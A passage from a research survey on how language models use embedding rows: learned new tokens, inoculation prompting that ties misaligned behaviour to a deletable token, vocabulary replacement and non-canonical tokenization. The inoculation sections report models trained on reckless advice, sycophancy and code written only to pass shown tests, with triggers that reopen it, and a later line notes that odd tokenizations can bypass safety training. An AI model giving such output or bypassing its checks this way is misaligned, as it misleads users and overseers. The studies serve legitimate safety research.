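| Produce the new token's concept | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Avoid "hallucinations", in English | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| Avoid "hallucinations", with all 20 definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

The negated token lowered the number of false answers, but mainly by making the model answer fewer questions. Accuracy on the questions it did attempt barely changed. The ordinary English word had the same effect, slightly more strongly. The new row therefore encoded a usable version of a meaning that Llama already had for an existing word, with no sign of improving on it.

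The positive instruction is weaker evidence of an opposite effect. It produced only 25 more hallucinations per 1,000 questions than no instruction, and it too made the model decline more questions. The fall in accuracy among attempted answers, from 46.7% to 34.6%, is clearer. Sastre and Rosá report a similar effect in both directions for recasting, in which a teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. There the token had one advantage over putting all the definitions into the prompt, in that the model followed its other instructions better, such as asking a further question.

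### Deleting a row that a behaviour depends on

The studies above kept the network fixed and used new rows to elicit behaviour from it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead trained the network to associate a bad behaviour with a new token, then deleted the token's rows.

Their starting point was inoculation prompting, a way to limit the damage when training data contain bad examples. Training a model on answers that include reckless advice about extreme sports, for example, can make it misaligned, meaning that its advice and stated aims become harmful even on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before the bad examples. The model learns to connect the recklessness with the instruction and shows much less of it when the instruction is absent. But the instruction is in plain English,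 so a user can bring the behaviour back by typing it.

Africa and Holmes replaced the English label with a token that nobody can type. They initialised its input and output rows as copies of the rows for "thing", then trained them on about 1,000 pairs of reckless and safe answers, with everything else fixed. The training tasks included naming the behaviour in an answer, recognising it and comparing answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, half bad and half clean, with the new token as the entire system prompt for the bad ones. This stage trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small additional matrices, and kept the new rows fixed. Finally, they removed both rows.

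They ran the procedure three times on each of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. To measure how dangerous the English label still was, they typed it in five wordings and asked eight general questions unrelated to sport. Qwen gave misaligned answers 32.1% of the time after stratified inoculation prompting, the best of the earlier English-label methods they ran, and 0.1% of the time after neologism inoculation prompting.

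These percentages describe two differently trained models, so the drop isn't the effect of deleting a row. Deletion alone changes very little as long as no prompt contains the token. In Africa and Holmes's checks, misalignment differed by at most one percentage point between having the rows attached and removing them. Removing the output row also prevents the model from generating the token and then processing it as input.

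The adapter had learned to give reckless advice, and deleting the two vectors removed only its usual trigger, not the behaviour. With the vectors restored and the token in the system prompt, the danger score for answers about sport was 0.52 to 0.55 higher than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Holmes also compared reckless and safe answers to the same question, and found that the token raised the log probability of the reckless answer relative to the safe one by 32 to 72 nats (natural-log units). Even the lower figure multiplies the relative probability by more than ten trillion, but this is the total over all the tokens in an answer, so the effect per token is much smaller.

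#### What the trained vector contributes

Africa and Holmes made two control tokens to test whether training the row mattered. The copied token skipped only the first step, so it kept the rows for "thing". The random-row token had a row with a random direction and typical length. They also trained an English-label model on the same mixture of bad and clean examples as the new-token model.

On sports, most of the protection against the English label came simply from using an untypeable token. The table also gives leakage, the average danger score under prompts that don't ask for reckless advice.

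| Label during fine-tuning | Misaligned after the typed English label: Qwen / Gemma / OLMo | Leakage: Qwen / Gemma / OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27.9% / 14.6% / 7.2% | 0.128 / 0.106 / 0.210 |
| Copied row | 0.7% / 5.0% / 0.7% | 0.122 / 0.146 / 0.287 |
| Trained row | 0.1% / 5.6% / 1.0% | 0.119 / 0.120 / 0.216 |

By the first measure, the copied row does about as well as the trained one, but the two differ when someone types "thing". The copied token and the ordinary word give the network nearly the same input, so whatever the model learns about one also applies to the other. On Qwen, typing "thing" raised the danger score by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.52 for the deleted token. With the trained token, no variant of "thing" that Africa and Holmes tried raised the score by more than 0.01. Deleting a row gives little protection if another row in the table is an almost perfect substitute.

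A random row has no such twin, but it wasn't a reliable alternative. On Qwen, the single letter "z" raised the danger score by 0.27, so the model had apparently learned to respond to any one-token system prompt. On OLMo, the random row leaked about as much as the copied one, while on Gemma its result was close to the trained row's. The gap between random and trained rows was larger in a programming task, where the bad examples contained code written only to pass the test shown in the question. Without any label, models with a random row wrote such code in 18% to 63% of their answers, compared with 4% to 6% for those with the trained row. But the trained row's result in this task depended on luck in training. Four tokens trained the same way on Qwen leaked between 4% and 14%, and their accuracy in recognising the behaviour didn't predict which would do best.

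The starting word also mattered. When training began from "dangerous" instead of "thing", Gemma gave misaligned answers 23% of the time when the English label was typed, compared with 5.6% for the standard version. An embedding row seems to keep some of the associations it starts with, as it did with the synonyms Gemma gave for its new words.

#### The row's meaning and its position

There is only weak evidence that the trained row works because it means "reckless". Before fine-tuning, the English label shifted the balance between reckless and safe answers by 4 to 14 nats. The trained token shifted it by at most 1.6 nats on Qwen and not at all on Gemma. Africa and Holmes also prompted each model for the meaning of the sports token. Qwen's outputs included "risky" and "careless", though "imbalance" was more common. Gemma produced "understand", "lied" and "succeed", and OLMo mostly produced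 words such as "entity" and "object". The method still worked on sports for all three models.

The row's position in the embedding table explains even less. On OLMo, the trained row was close to "thing" (cosine similarity of about 0.77), yet typing "thing" didn't reproduce the reckless advice. The random row was further from the existing vocabulary than any trained row, but the model responded to it much as it would to an ordinary short prompt.

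Measurements inside the network were more informative. Africa and Holmes recorded the internal vector at the end of each of about 1,040 typed system prompts and compared these vectors with the one produced by the deleted token. On fine-tuned OLMo, the token's vector was 22 times as far from the nearest typed prompt as typed prompts usually were from one another. Before fine-tuning, the ratio was 1.3. In all three models, the separation was absent in the first sampled layer and developed between about 15% and 40% of the way through the network. Two rows can therefore be close together in the table and still lead to very different behaviour if training has made the layers process them differently.

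This fits the results on names and noise, but it doesn't settle the dispute about where a model stores facts. The separation is a property of internal vectors, and Africa and Holmes didn't try to locate the weights responsible for it.

#### Where deletion did not help

Hiding a behaviour behind a token works only if the model associates the behaviour with that token. In the sycophancy task, the bad examples had the model confirm whatever answer the user proposed. After training without inoculation, Qwen confirmed wrong answers 29.8% of the time. Stratified inoculation prompting reduced this to 17.7% with an English label, but only to 27.4% with the new token. On OLMo, the new token raised the rate slightly, from 14.9% without inoculation to 18.1%. None of these prompts contained a label, so the missing row could not block the behaviour.

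The failure occurred because fine-tuning had also changed the models' normal behaviour, not because the token was poorly trained. The models could recognise and compare sycophantic answers well enough, and inside the network the token's vector was as well separated from typed prompts as in the tasks that worked.

The harassment task failed for another reason. Its English label is an instruction to write "a very mean and disrespectful response", which a model can follow without special training. The original Qwen scored 59 out of 100 for harassment under this label. The version with the new token scored 50, whereas stratified inoculation with the English label lowered the score to 25. Gemma's new-token version scored 54, far above the original model's 13. The English label was the better choice here, and removing a row did not affect the ordinary words that can prompt the same behaviour.

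The method can also hide a desired habit by attaching part of it to the new token along with the bad one. The sports and finance examples included historical background that the model was supposed to keep providing. Qwen did so in 98.5% of its finance answers, but OLMo did so in only 26.5%, compared with 47.2% after stratified inoculation.

### A new token in an English setting

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a new token its meaning by training all of Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between the model's general training and its training as an assistant. The new token stood for a "quarantine" mode. The documents described AI systems that gave harmful advice or deceived people in this mode but behaved well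 outside it.

After some ordinary assistant training, they fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice under system prompts that contained the token. When they tested it without the token, its average misalignment rate was 0.21 on questions like those in the fine-tuning data and 0.17 on a broader set of tests. A comparison model had received the same system prompts but not the special documents, and its tokenizer split the token's string into ordinary pieces. Its rates were 0.49 and 0.41.

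So the new token and its documents helped. But words that merely resembled the training context reopened the way to the bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the usual test prompt, "You are an AI assistant", with versions that added a mode:

| Mode named in the prompt | Similar questions | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
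| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |

None of these prompts contained the new token. With "quarantine", the model was about as misaligned on the familiar questions as the comparison model was under its ordinary prompt. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave almost no misaligned answers under any of the four prompts, so the words alone didn't have this effect. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from scores for its own answers, English synonyms for the token often worked too, though results varied a lot between training runs.

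The connection with the English word "quarantine" can't have come from the new token's string, so it must have come from the documents, the fine-tuning prompts or the row's initial values. The sentence itself may also have mattered, since all the cues named a "mode", much as the fine-tuning prompts had. A prompt with an unrelated word in the same place would help separate these possibilities.

Africa and Holmes suggest that midtraining gave weaker results because it didn't tie the behaviour to the token during fine-tuning. But O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune on risky advice with the token in the prompt, so the English around the token seems a likelier cause. In one variant, Africa and Holmes added a sentence containing the new token to the English label instead of using the token alone. The behaviour stayed attached to the English part, and typing the label still produced misaligned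 answers on Gemma 28% of the time. The models and training data differ too much for this to be a direct test, but it is some evidence that a behaviour can attach to familiar words instead of a new token beside them.

The documents' content accounted for only part of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents in which the special mode made the assistant talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These harmless versions lowered misalignment by an average of 13 percentage points on the broader tests, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the harmless versions lowered it by 9 points and the documents about unsafe behaviour by 31.5.

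The method was also no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, which did about equally well on the broader tests and better on the familiar questions. It was hard to reproduce at other model sizes. It didn't work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters, and it helped mainly on the broader tests on one with 550 billion. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of the documents and higher again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model had by then read so much about misbehaving AI systems that the restriction to one mode had less effect.

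## Replacing the whole vocabulary of a trained model

Developers who give a trained model a new tokenizer have to fill a new embedding table, often with more than 100,000 rows. The layers can stay as they are and keep what they have learned about dogs and barking, but that learning is only useful if the new vectors can still activate it. Neologism learning showed that a single new row can elicit existing behaviour from frozen layers, but in those experiments almost every other token in the prompt still had its old row.

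Permutation equivariance guarantees an exact match only if the two vocabularies contain the same strings, and real vocabularies overlap only in part. *TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) reports that the overlap with the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of English-centred research models, is about 33% for Llama 3 and 6% for Gemma. The embedding rows for unshared tokens need values from another source.

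### Scrambled English

An early controlled experiment gave pessimistic results. In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) studied what makes it hard to move an English model to another language. Real languages differ from English in many ways at once, so they altered English in one respect at a time and measured how well RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, did on GLUE, a set of nine language tests.

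In one version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the model directly on the altered tests. In the other, they first continued its general training on 15 million tokens of altered Wikipedia text, about 0.45% as much as its original training data. These are the averages of their scores over the nine tests:

| Change to English or to the table | Fine-tuned directly | After 15 million more tokens |
|---|---|---|
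| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| French word order in phrases | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Reversed word order | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random word order | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Tokens exchanged with one another | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| New random rows | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Even putting words in random order did less damage than breaking the link between words and their vectors. The extra training closed about half the gap caused by the broken link, so Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models "cannot recover" from it is a little too strong. Recovery varied widely between tasks. With random rows, the score for judging how similar two sentences are rose from 0.06 to 0.77, against 0.89 for the unaltered model. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical reached only 0.06, against 0.59. Two other models, DeBERTa and XLM-R, showed the same pattern.

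The exchanged tokens are the more revealing case because exchanging rows, as with "cat" and "dog", destroys no association. Putting the rows back in order before the extra training would restore the model completely. Yet 15 million tokens of training weren't enough to reconnect the associations to the right words.

Wu and colleagues also combined random embedding rows with French and Dutch tokenizers, which split English words badly. They conclude that tokenizer quality hardly matters until the model has good rows. Their detailed scores do not clearly support this. With direct fine-tuning, the two foreign tokenizers scored 0.63 and 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the original, but after the extra training all three scored about the same.

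### Starting values for the new rows

Random embeddings are a poor starting point, and developers rarely need them. If a string is in both vocabularies, they can copy its old embedding. For a new string, they often use Fast Vocabulary Transfer, which Purason and colleagues describe as splitting the string with the old tokenizer and averaging the embeddings of the pieces.

Suppose a new vocabulary has "quantum mechanics" as a single token, while the old one has "quantum" with row (4,0) and "mechanics" with row (0,2). The average of the two old rows is ((4+0)/2, (0+2)/2) = (2,1).

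A plain average ignores the order of the pieces. If the old tokenizer built both "overtake" and "takeover" from "over" and "take", the two words would start with the same row. Nakash, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiVocab*, therefore weight the pieces by position. For piece i of a new token, the weights are

w_i = exp(2i) / Σ_j exp(2j) for the input row

w_i = exp(−2i) / Σ_j exp(−2j) for the output row

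With two pieces, the weights for the input row are 0.12 and 0.88, so the input row for "quantum mechanics" is 0.12 × (4,0) + 0.88 × (0,2) = (0.48, 1.76), which is close to "mechanics". The output row reverses the weights. If the old output rows had the same values as the input rows, the new one would be (3.52, 0.24), which is close to "quantum".

The difference arises because the model generates text from left to right. Before the vocabulary changed, a model about to write "quantum mechanics" would have given a high score to "quantum", so the new token's output row should resemble the one for "quantum". Once the token is in the text, the next word has to follow "mechanics", so the token's input row should resemble the one for "mechanics".

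TokAlign matches new tokens to old ones by the tokens they occur near, rather than by their pieces. Li and colleagues split the same large collection of text with the old and the new tokenizer and trained GloVe vectors on each version. These vectors represent a token by how often it occurs near other tokens. Each new token then gets the input and output rows of the old token with the most similar GloVe vector, while shared tokens keep their own rows.

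Some matches are bizarre. When Li and colleagues gave Pythia the Gemma vocabulary, the Korean token for "why" got the row for " cholesterol", and the Chinese token for "eat" got the row for "kernel". Li and colleagues suggest this happens because pieces of words have little meaning of their own. It may also happen because separately trained sets of vectors can have different orientations, which makes direct comparison unreliable. A variant that describes each token by its similarity to 300 shared tokens avoids this problem and did slightly better.

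### Before and after retraining

None of these starting values gives a model that is ready to use.

| Method and model | Measure | Original | Directly after replacement | After training | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiVocab, Mistral 7B | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 58% | 40% | 62% | 2.9 to 8.3 million tokens of text per subject |
| TokAlign, Pythia 1B with Qwen2's vocabulary | Perplexity on English (lower is better) | 21.7 | about 100 | 23.6 | 2,000 steps on several languages |
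| TokAlign, Pythia 1B with Gemma's vocabulary | Average of six tests | 49.6% | not reported | 48.4% | about 10 billion tokens |
| ReTok, Llama 3 8B | Average of nine tests | 56.1 | not reported | 55.4 | total not reported |

Nakash and colleagues changed the least. They replaced 10,000 of Mistral's 32,768 vocabulary entries with words and phrases that were common in their texts on earth science, the history of physics, or games. Most of the entries they removed hardly occurred in those texts. Immediately afterwards, accuracy on earth science fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four answers. They then trained both embedding tables and the first and last layers for about four hours on a single graphics processor. This brought average accuracy to 62%, compared with 64% for an unaltered Mistral fine-tuned on the same texts. The new vocabulary also cut the number of tokens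 by about a quarter.

Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average surprise per token. With TokAlign's starting rows, perplexity on English rose to nearly five times its old value. But before any further training, the model still chose the right ending for 61.0% of short English stories, down from 64.3%, where guessing between the two endings would give 50%. Picking the better of two endings is evidently much easier than giving every next token a good probability.

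Averaged over 13 languages, perplexity was 8.2 in the original Pythia, about 120 directly after the replacement and 6.9 after training. The retrained model had been trained on more text in these languages than the original, so its lower perplexity doesn't show that the new vocabulary improved the model. On English, the retrained model was slightly worse.

#### Only the rows retrained

In most of these experiments, training also changed the layers, so a good final score can't show that the new vectors give access to what the original layers had learned. *ReTok* (2024) is a cleaner test because Gu, Zhao and colleagues trained only the input and output tables and kept the rest of the model fixed. They copied the rows of shared tokens and started each new token's row as the average of its pieces' rows. The average score over nine tests fell from 33.5 to 33.2 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, from 39.2 to 37.7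 for Aquila2-7B and from 56.1 to 55.4 for Llama 3 8B.

The Llama result is weaker evidence than the results for Qwen and Aquila, which had different tokenizers to begin with. Gu and colleagues made their new vocabulary by adding Chinese entries to Llama 3's own, so about nine tenths of Llama's new embedding rows were copies. The training was also not short. Gu and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, and at their batch size those steps alone used 384 million tokens.

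Retraining the tables also changed Aquila's abilities. Its score on CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, fell from 49.9 to 41.5, even though the new vocabulary was designed to represent Chinese more compactly. Its score on a programming test rose from 6.1 to 14.0. Since the layers were fixed, both changes must have come from the rows. Gu and colleagues think their training text may be the cause, because it contained a lot of code and relatively little Chinese. They ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

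### What copied rows preserve

Li and colleagues replaced Pythia 1B's vocabulary with Gemma's and compared several ways to initialize the new embedding rows, using the same amount of training text for each. Focus computes each new row as a weighted sum of the rows for tokens that appear in both vocabularies. ZeTT trains a second network to predict the rows.

| Starting values for tokens without an old row | Average of six tests after training |
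|---|---|
| Random numbers | 35.6% |
| The row of a randomly chosen old token | 35.4% |
| The average of all old rows | 42.8% |
| Focus | 45.0% |
| ZeTT | 45.5% |
| TokAlign | 48.4% |
| Original model | 49.6% |

Guessing would score 37.5% on these tests. The two random methods therefore left the model no better than chance, although it still had all its old layers and the copied rows for the shared tokens, and had just been trained on about 10 billion tokens. Copied rows preserve little if they make up only a small part of the embedding table and the other rows are random.

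In the same comparison, the models with random rows also trained on 10 billion tokens of text, but they learned nothing that the tests could detect. That much text alone therefore doesn't explain the better results. Most of TokAlign's final score must depend on what Pythia already knew, and on starting rows that gave training access to it.

Li and colleagues report that TokAlign retained 97.6% of the original performance with Gemma's vocabulary. That figure is a bit flattering, because even the model with random rows retained 72%. TokAlign recovered about 92% of the gap between the random-row model's score and the original score at 1 billion parameters, and 94% at 2.8 billion.

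A larger overlap between the vocabularies also helped. With Llama 3's vocabulary, which shares far more strings with Pythia's, the models retained 99.1% by the same measure. With 2 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion, Pythia 1B did slightly worse, reaching 46.2% with Gemma's vocabulary. This is consistent with earlier studies cited by Purason and colleagues, which found that large vocabulary changes need extensive further training.

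### Why the scrambled models didn't recover

The later successes probably depended on better starting rows, not only on more training or larger models. Li and colleagues used more than 600 times as many tokens as Wu and colleagues, and random rows still failed. Random rows did just as badly in Pythia 2.8B, so model size doesn't explain the successes either, at least in this range.

Starting rows explain much more. Nakash and colleagues used at most 8.3 million tokens of text, about half of what Wu and colleagues used, and this was enough for new rows that started as averages. In one comparison, another language model rated the fluency and logic of the retrained model's writing from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.16 with position-weighted rows, 3.07 with plain averages and 1.47 with random rows. Most of the improvement over random rows therefore came from starting with the old pieces, and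 the position weights added little.

The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues tested only initializations that contained no information about which vector belonged to which word. Their exchanged tokens correspond closely to the randomly chosen old rows in Pythia. In both cases, the vectors themselves were good but helped no more than random numbers did.

This comparison has some weak points. Nakash and colleagues kept more than two thirds of the old vocabulary and stayed within English, a much milder change than replacing the whole table. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate for the rival methods to keep training stable, which may have slowed the recovery from random rows. RoBERTa's partial recovery can't be compared directly with Pythia's complete failure, because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each test, while Pythia was tested without that fine-tuning.

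### Fitting rows to the old model's behaviour

An average can be a good start and still leave something out. *Token Distillation* gives the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of these rows has to contain anything about taste, because the layers can work out the meaning when they combine the pieces. *Token Distillation* (2025) therefore uses the old model as a teacher. The frozen model processes the same text twice, once with the old pieces and once with the new token, and training looks for the row e that minimises

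average over matching positions i of ‖h_i(new token) − h_i(old pieces)‖²

where h_i is the vector inside the network at position i. If the difference reached zero, the later text would be unable to tell the new token from the old pieces, at least at the layer where the method compares them.

Linder (2025), in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, criticised this method under its earlier name, AweDist, arguing that predictions are what matter and that a squared difference between internal vectors is only a stand-in for them. His version compares next-token probabilities instead. The teacher takes the old pieces as input and outputs the distribution P. The student, which is the same model with new input rows, takes the new tokens and outputs Q over the old vocabulary. Training changes only the new input rows, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. The old model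 can't supply targets for the new output rows because it has never scored those tokens. Each new output row therefore starts as a copy of the output row for its token's first piece and learns from ordinary next-token prediction.

Linder added 800 tokens to a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters. One of them was "fibonacci", which the old tokenizer had split into "fib", "ona" and "cci". When the new token's embedding row was learned by distillation, the model responded to a request for a function that calculates the Fibonacci sequence by naming it "fibonaccionacci". The rest of the code, including the recursion, was correct. According to Linder, the distilled row still contained much of the embedding for "fib", so the model continued the word as if only "fib" had come before. A row trained on ordinary next-token prediction was closer to "cci", and with it the model wrote the name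 correctly. This is one example, but it fits the reasoning behind AdaptiVocab's weights and suggests that a new row can activate what the model has learned about a word and still disrupt its spelling.

Linder then trained both full embedding tables and a small adapter in the layers, and tested the models on 1,951 programming problems. The model whose rows started as averages and then went through distillation solved 28.5% of them, compared with 23.6% when ordinary training replaced distillation. The original model solved 26.0%, and a version of it with further training but no new tokens solved 27.0%. The distilled model's lead over either of these is not statistically significant, so the claim that the new vocabulary improved the model is unproven. When Linder trained the layers themselves instead of an adapter, the models trained with distillation and with ordinary training solved the same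 number of problems.

Models also failed tests when they wrote an explanation instead of continuing the code, and this accounted for many of the failures. With that caveat, the starting row mattered here too. Distillation from random rows scored lowest of all the methods, at 22.7%, even though its training targets came from the original model.

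## Cutting the same text into different tokens

Replacing a vocabulary changes both the embedding rows and how the tokenizer splits text. Researchers can study the second change alone by keeping the vocabulary and weights fixed and spelling the same text with a different sequence of existing tokens. The embedding rows stay the same, but the model receives them in combinations that were rare in its training data.

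Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use the word "revolution" as an example. Suppose a vocabulary contains every single letter, plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization of a text is the one the tokenizer chooses, here the single token "revolution". Non-canonical tokenizations spell the same word with other tokens, such as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. This small vocabulary allows nine tokenizations of "revolution", and a sentence in a real vocabulary usually has far more.

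All nine versions decode to the same text, but the network receives one vector for the first and ten other vectors for the last. If a model's associations with revolutions depended on the embedding row for "revolution", they would disappear when the word arrived as letters. Outside experiments, deleting a merge rule from a tokenizer also changes how it cuts some words.

### Random pieces and single letters

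*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, which have additional training on requests and answers. The 20 English benchmarks covered science, general knowledge, reading, mathematics and other subjects. Each model received the questions tokenized in three ways: in canonical form, with tokens split at random into smaller vocabulary entries, and as single characters. The table gives the share of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

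| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model can earn points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score but only about 14% of its margin above chance. TriviaQA is a better test of associations because it requires short factual answers. Single-character splitting lowered Qwen's TriviaQA score from 70.0% to 66.2%, Llama's from 76.6% to 63.0% and OLMo's from 70.0% to 35.2%. Qwen could evidently still use most of its factual associations when no word was given as its usual token.

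Zheng and colleagues varied how finely they split text by skipping each merge rule with a fixed probability, which produced token sequences of different lengths. Models tended to lose more of their score when the sequences were longer relative to the canonical ones.

On some tasks, though, an unusual tokenization helped. Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, from 36.5% to 70.2%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, which gives "1", "000" and "000". But splitting text into single characters doesn't reliably help with tasks about letters. On CUTE, a benchmark that includes many such tasks, it lowered Llama's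 score from 68.0% to 52.7%.

### Why base models write nonsense

Base models, which have had only general training on text, do much worse when first given text cut in an unfamiliar way. When Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, at most 32% of the words in the output were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement from base to instruction-tuned models came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers.

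To find out which part of this stage mattered, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways. With the usual chat format, its spelling score on character-level prompts was 0.79. When they removed the markers that separate the request from the answer, the score fell to 0.07. When they kept the markers but put half of a single passage on each side of them, the score was 0.18. The model apparently had to learn that an answer doesn't continue the style of the request.

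Two simpler tests support this explanation. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated words split into single characters 90.8% and 92.0% of the time. But when they had to distinguish a misspelled word from a correctly spelled word in an unusual tokenization, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both versions could therefore identify the words but handled them much like typos. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings after a prompt that appears misspelled.

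Garbled output is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost its associations with a word. The repetition test is also limited, because it checks only whether the model can recover a word, not whether "dog" split into three single-letter tokens makes " barks" as likely as the ordinary token does.

### Other languages

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 24% of its canonical score with random tokenizations, Qwen3-8B lost 11% and Gemma-3-12B lost 10%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41%, 16% and 21%. These random tokens could cross the canonical boundaries, but those of Zheng and colleagues could not, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

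Longer sequences might explain the losses, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. They conclude that the gap largely persists, but the average loss over the 24 languages they list was only 2.8 percentage points. Judging by the scores, the model was probably Qwen3-8B, which lost 6.5 points with unrestricted random tokenizations. Length may therefore matter a lot, although tokenizations close to the canonical length probably also move fewer boundaries.

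Ghosh and Jyothi found that languages were more sensitive to further changes when the tokenizer already cut their words into many pieces. This pattern reverses at the extreme because there is almost nothing left to cut. Qwen's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations, compared with roughly 10^60 for Gemma. Random tokenizations lowered Qwen's accuracy in Gujarati by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2. Qwen's smaller loss is weak evidence of robustness because the test hardly changed its input.

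Random tokenization hurt larger models somewhat less. On a reading test, it lowered scores by 14.6% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% for the one with 14 billion. Ghosh and Jyothi also cite earlier work in which unusual tokenizations bypassed safety training without changing the text, so safety tests that use only the canonical tokenization can miss failures.

### Training on varied tokenizations

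Fine-tuning can make a model much less dependent on the canonical tokenization, at least for one kind of task. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on a game about the letters in words. After training on canonical tokens, the model scored 94.0% on canonical questions and 64.2% on random tokenizations of them. When they randomly split a moderate number of the training tokens, it scored 94.8% on canonical questions and 94.3% on random tokenizations. A model trained on completely random tokenizations did better on random input (98.8%) than on canonical input (92.8%), which may be because smaller pieces make the letters easier to find.

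The benefit in other languages is less clear. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each tokenized 30 ways, then tested it in all the languages in their study. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical input and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random input. The relative loss from random tokenization was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% afterwards, so the model had not become less sensitive to tokenization. Fine-tuning on the canonical version repeated 30 times instead increased the loss to 9.4%. Varied tokenizations therefore kept fine-tuning from making the model more sensitive, a more modest result than the "effective mitigation" Ghosh and Jyothi claim.

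Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Steger and colleagues used about nine times as many training questions and tested the model on the same game. Ghosh and Jyothi trained only in English and tested mostly in other languages.

A frozen model can also adapt a little from examples in its prompt. Steger and colleagues put ten solved questions before each new question and tokenized the new one randomly. When they also split the tokens in the solved questions, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the letter game rose from 70.3% to 81.8%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose only from 50.2% to 50.9%.

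### How the early layers rebuild a word

To use what it has learned about a word split into several tokens, a model must combine information from all the pieces. No position receives information from later ones, so the position of the last piece is the first that can represent the whole word. If "cats" is split into "ca" and "ts", attention carries information from "ca" to the position of "ts". A feed-forward step then combines it with the vector already there. The result resembles the vector for "cats", and later layers can treat it as if the word had been a single token.

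In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found these two steps in layer 1 of Llama2-7B. They used activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs, as causal tracing does. This is a causal test because it changes the calculation instead of only observing it. For longer words, information from an early piece sometimes travelled to the last one through the pieces in between.

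#### Reading the word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that had their own token in Llama2-7B, split each at random into two to five pieces, and ran the pieces through the model with some preceding text. At every layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the input embedding table. The original word's row was the best match for more than 80% of the words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. For words with a typo, it was the best match less often, about 40% of the time.

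These matches are correlations, so they suggest that the network has rebuilt the word but not that later layers use the result. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to a causal test with words that are split into several tokens, such as "unhappiness". They took the internal vector at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases. A single internal vector can therefore represent a whole word that isn't in the vocabulary. But for 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

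The rebuilt vector seems to replace information about the word's pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that in the early layers of two Llama models, information about individual tokens disappears from the last position of a multi-token word or name. This finding, too, is observational and doesn't establish that the erasure is necessary.

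#### Removing the rebuilt word

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, asked whether models need the rebuilt words to answer questions. They gave three models character-level questions and compared the vectors in each layer with the embedding table. A canonical token counted as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions:

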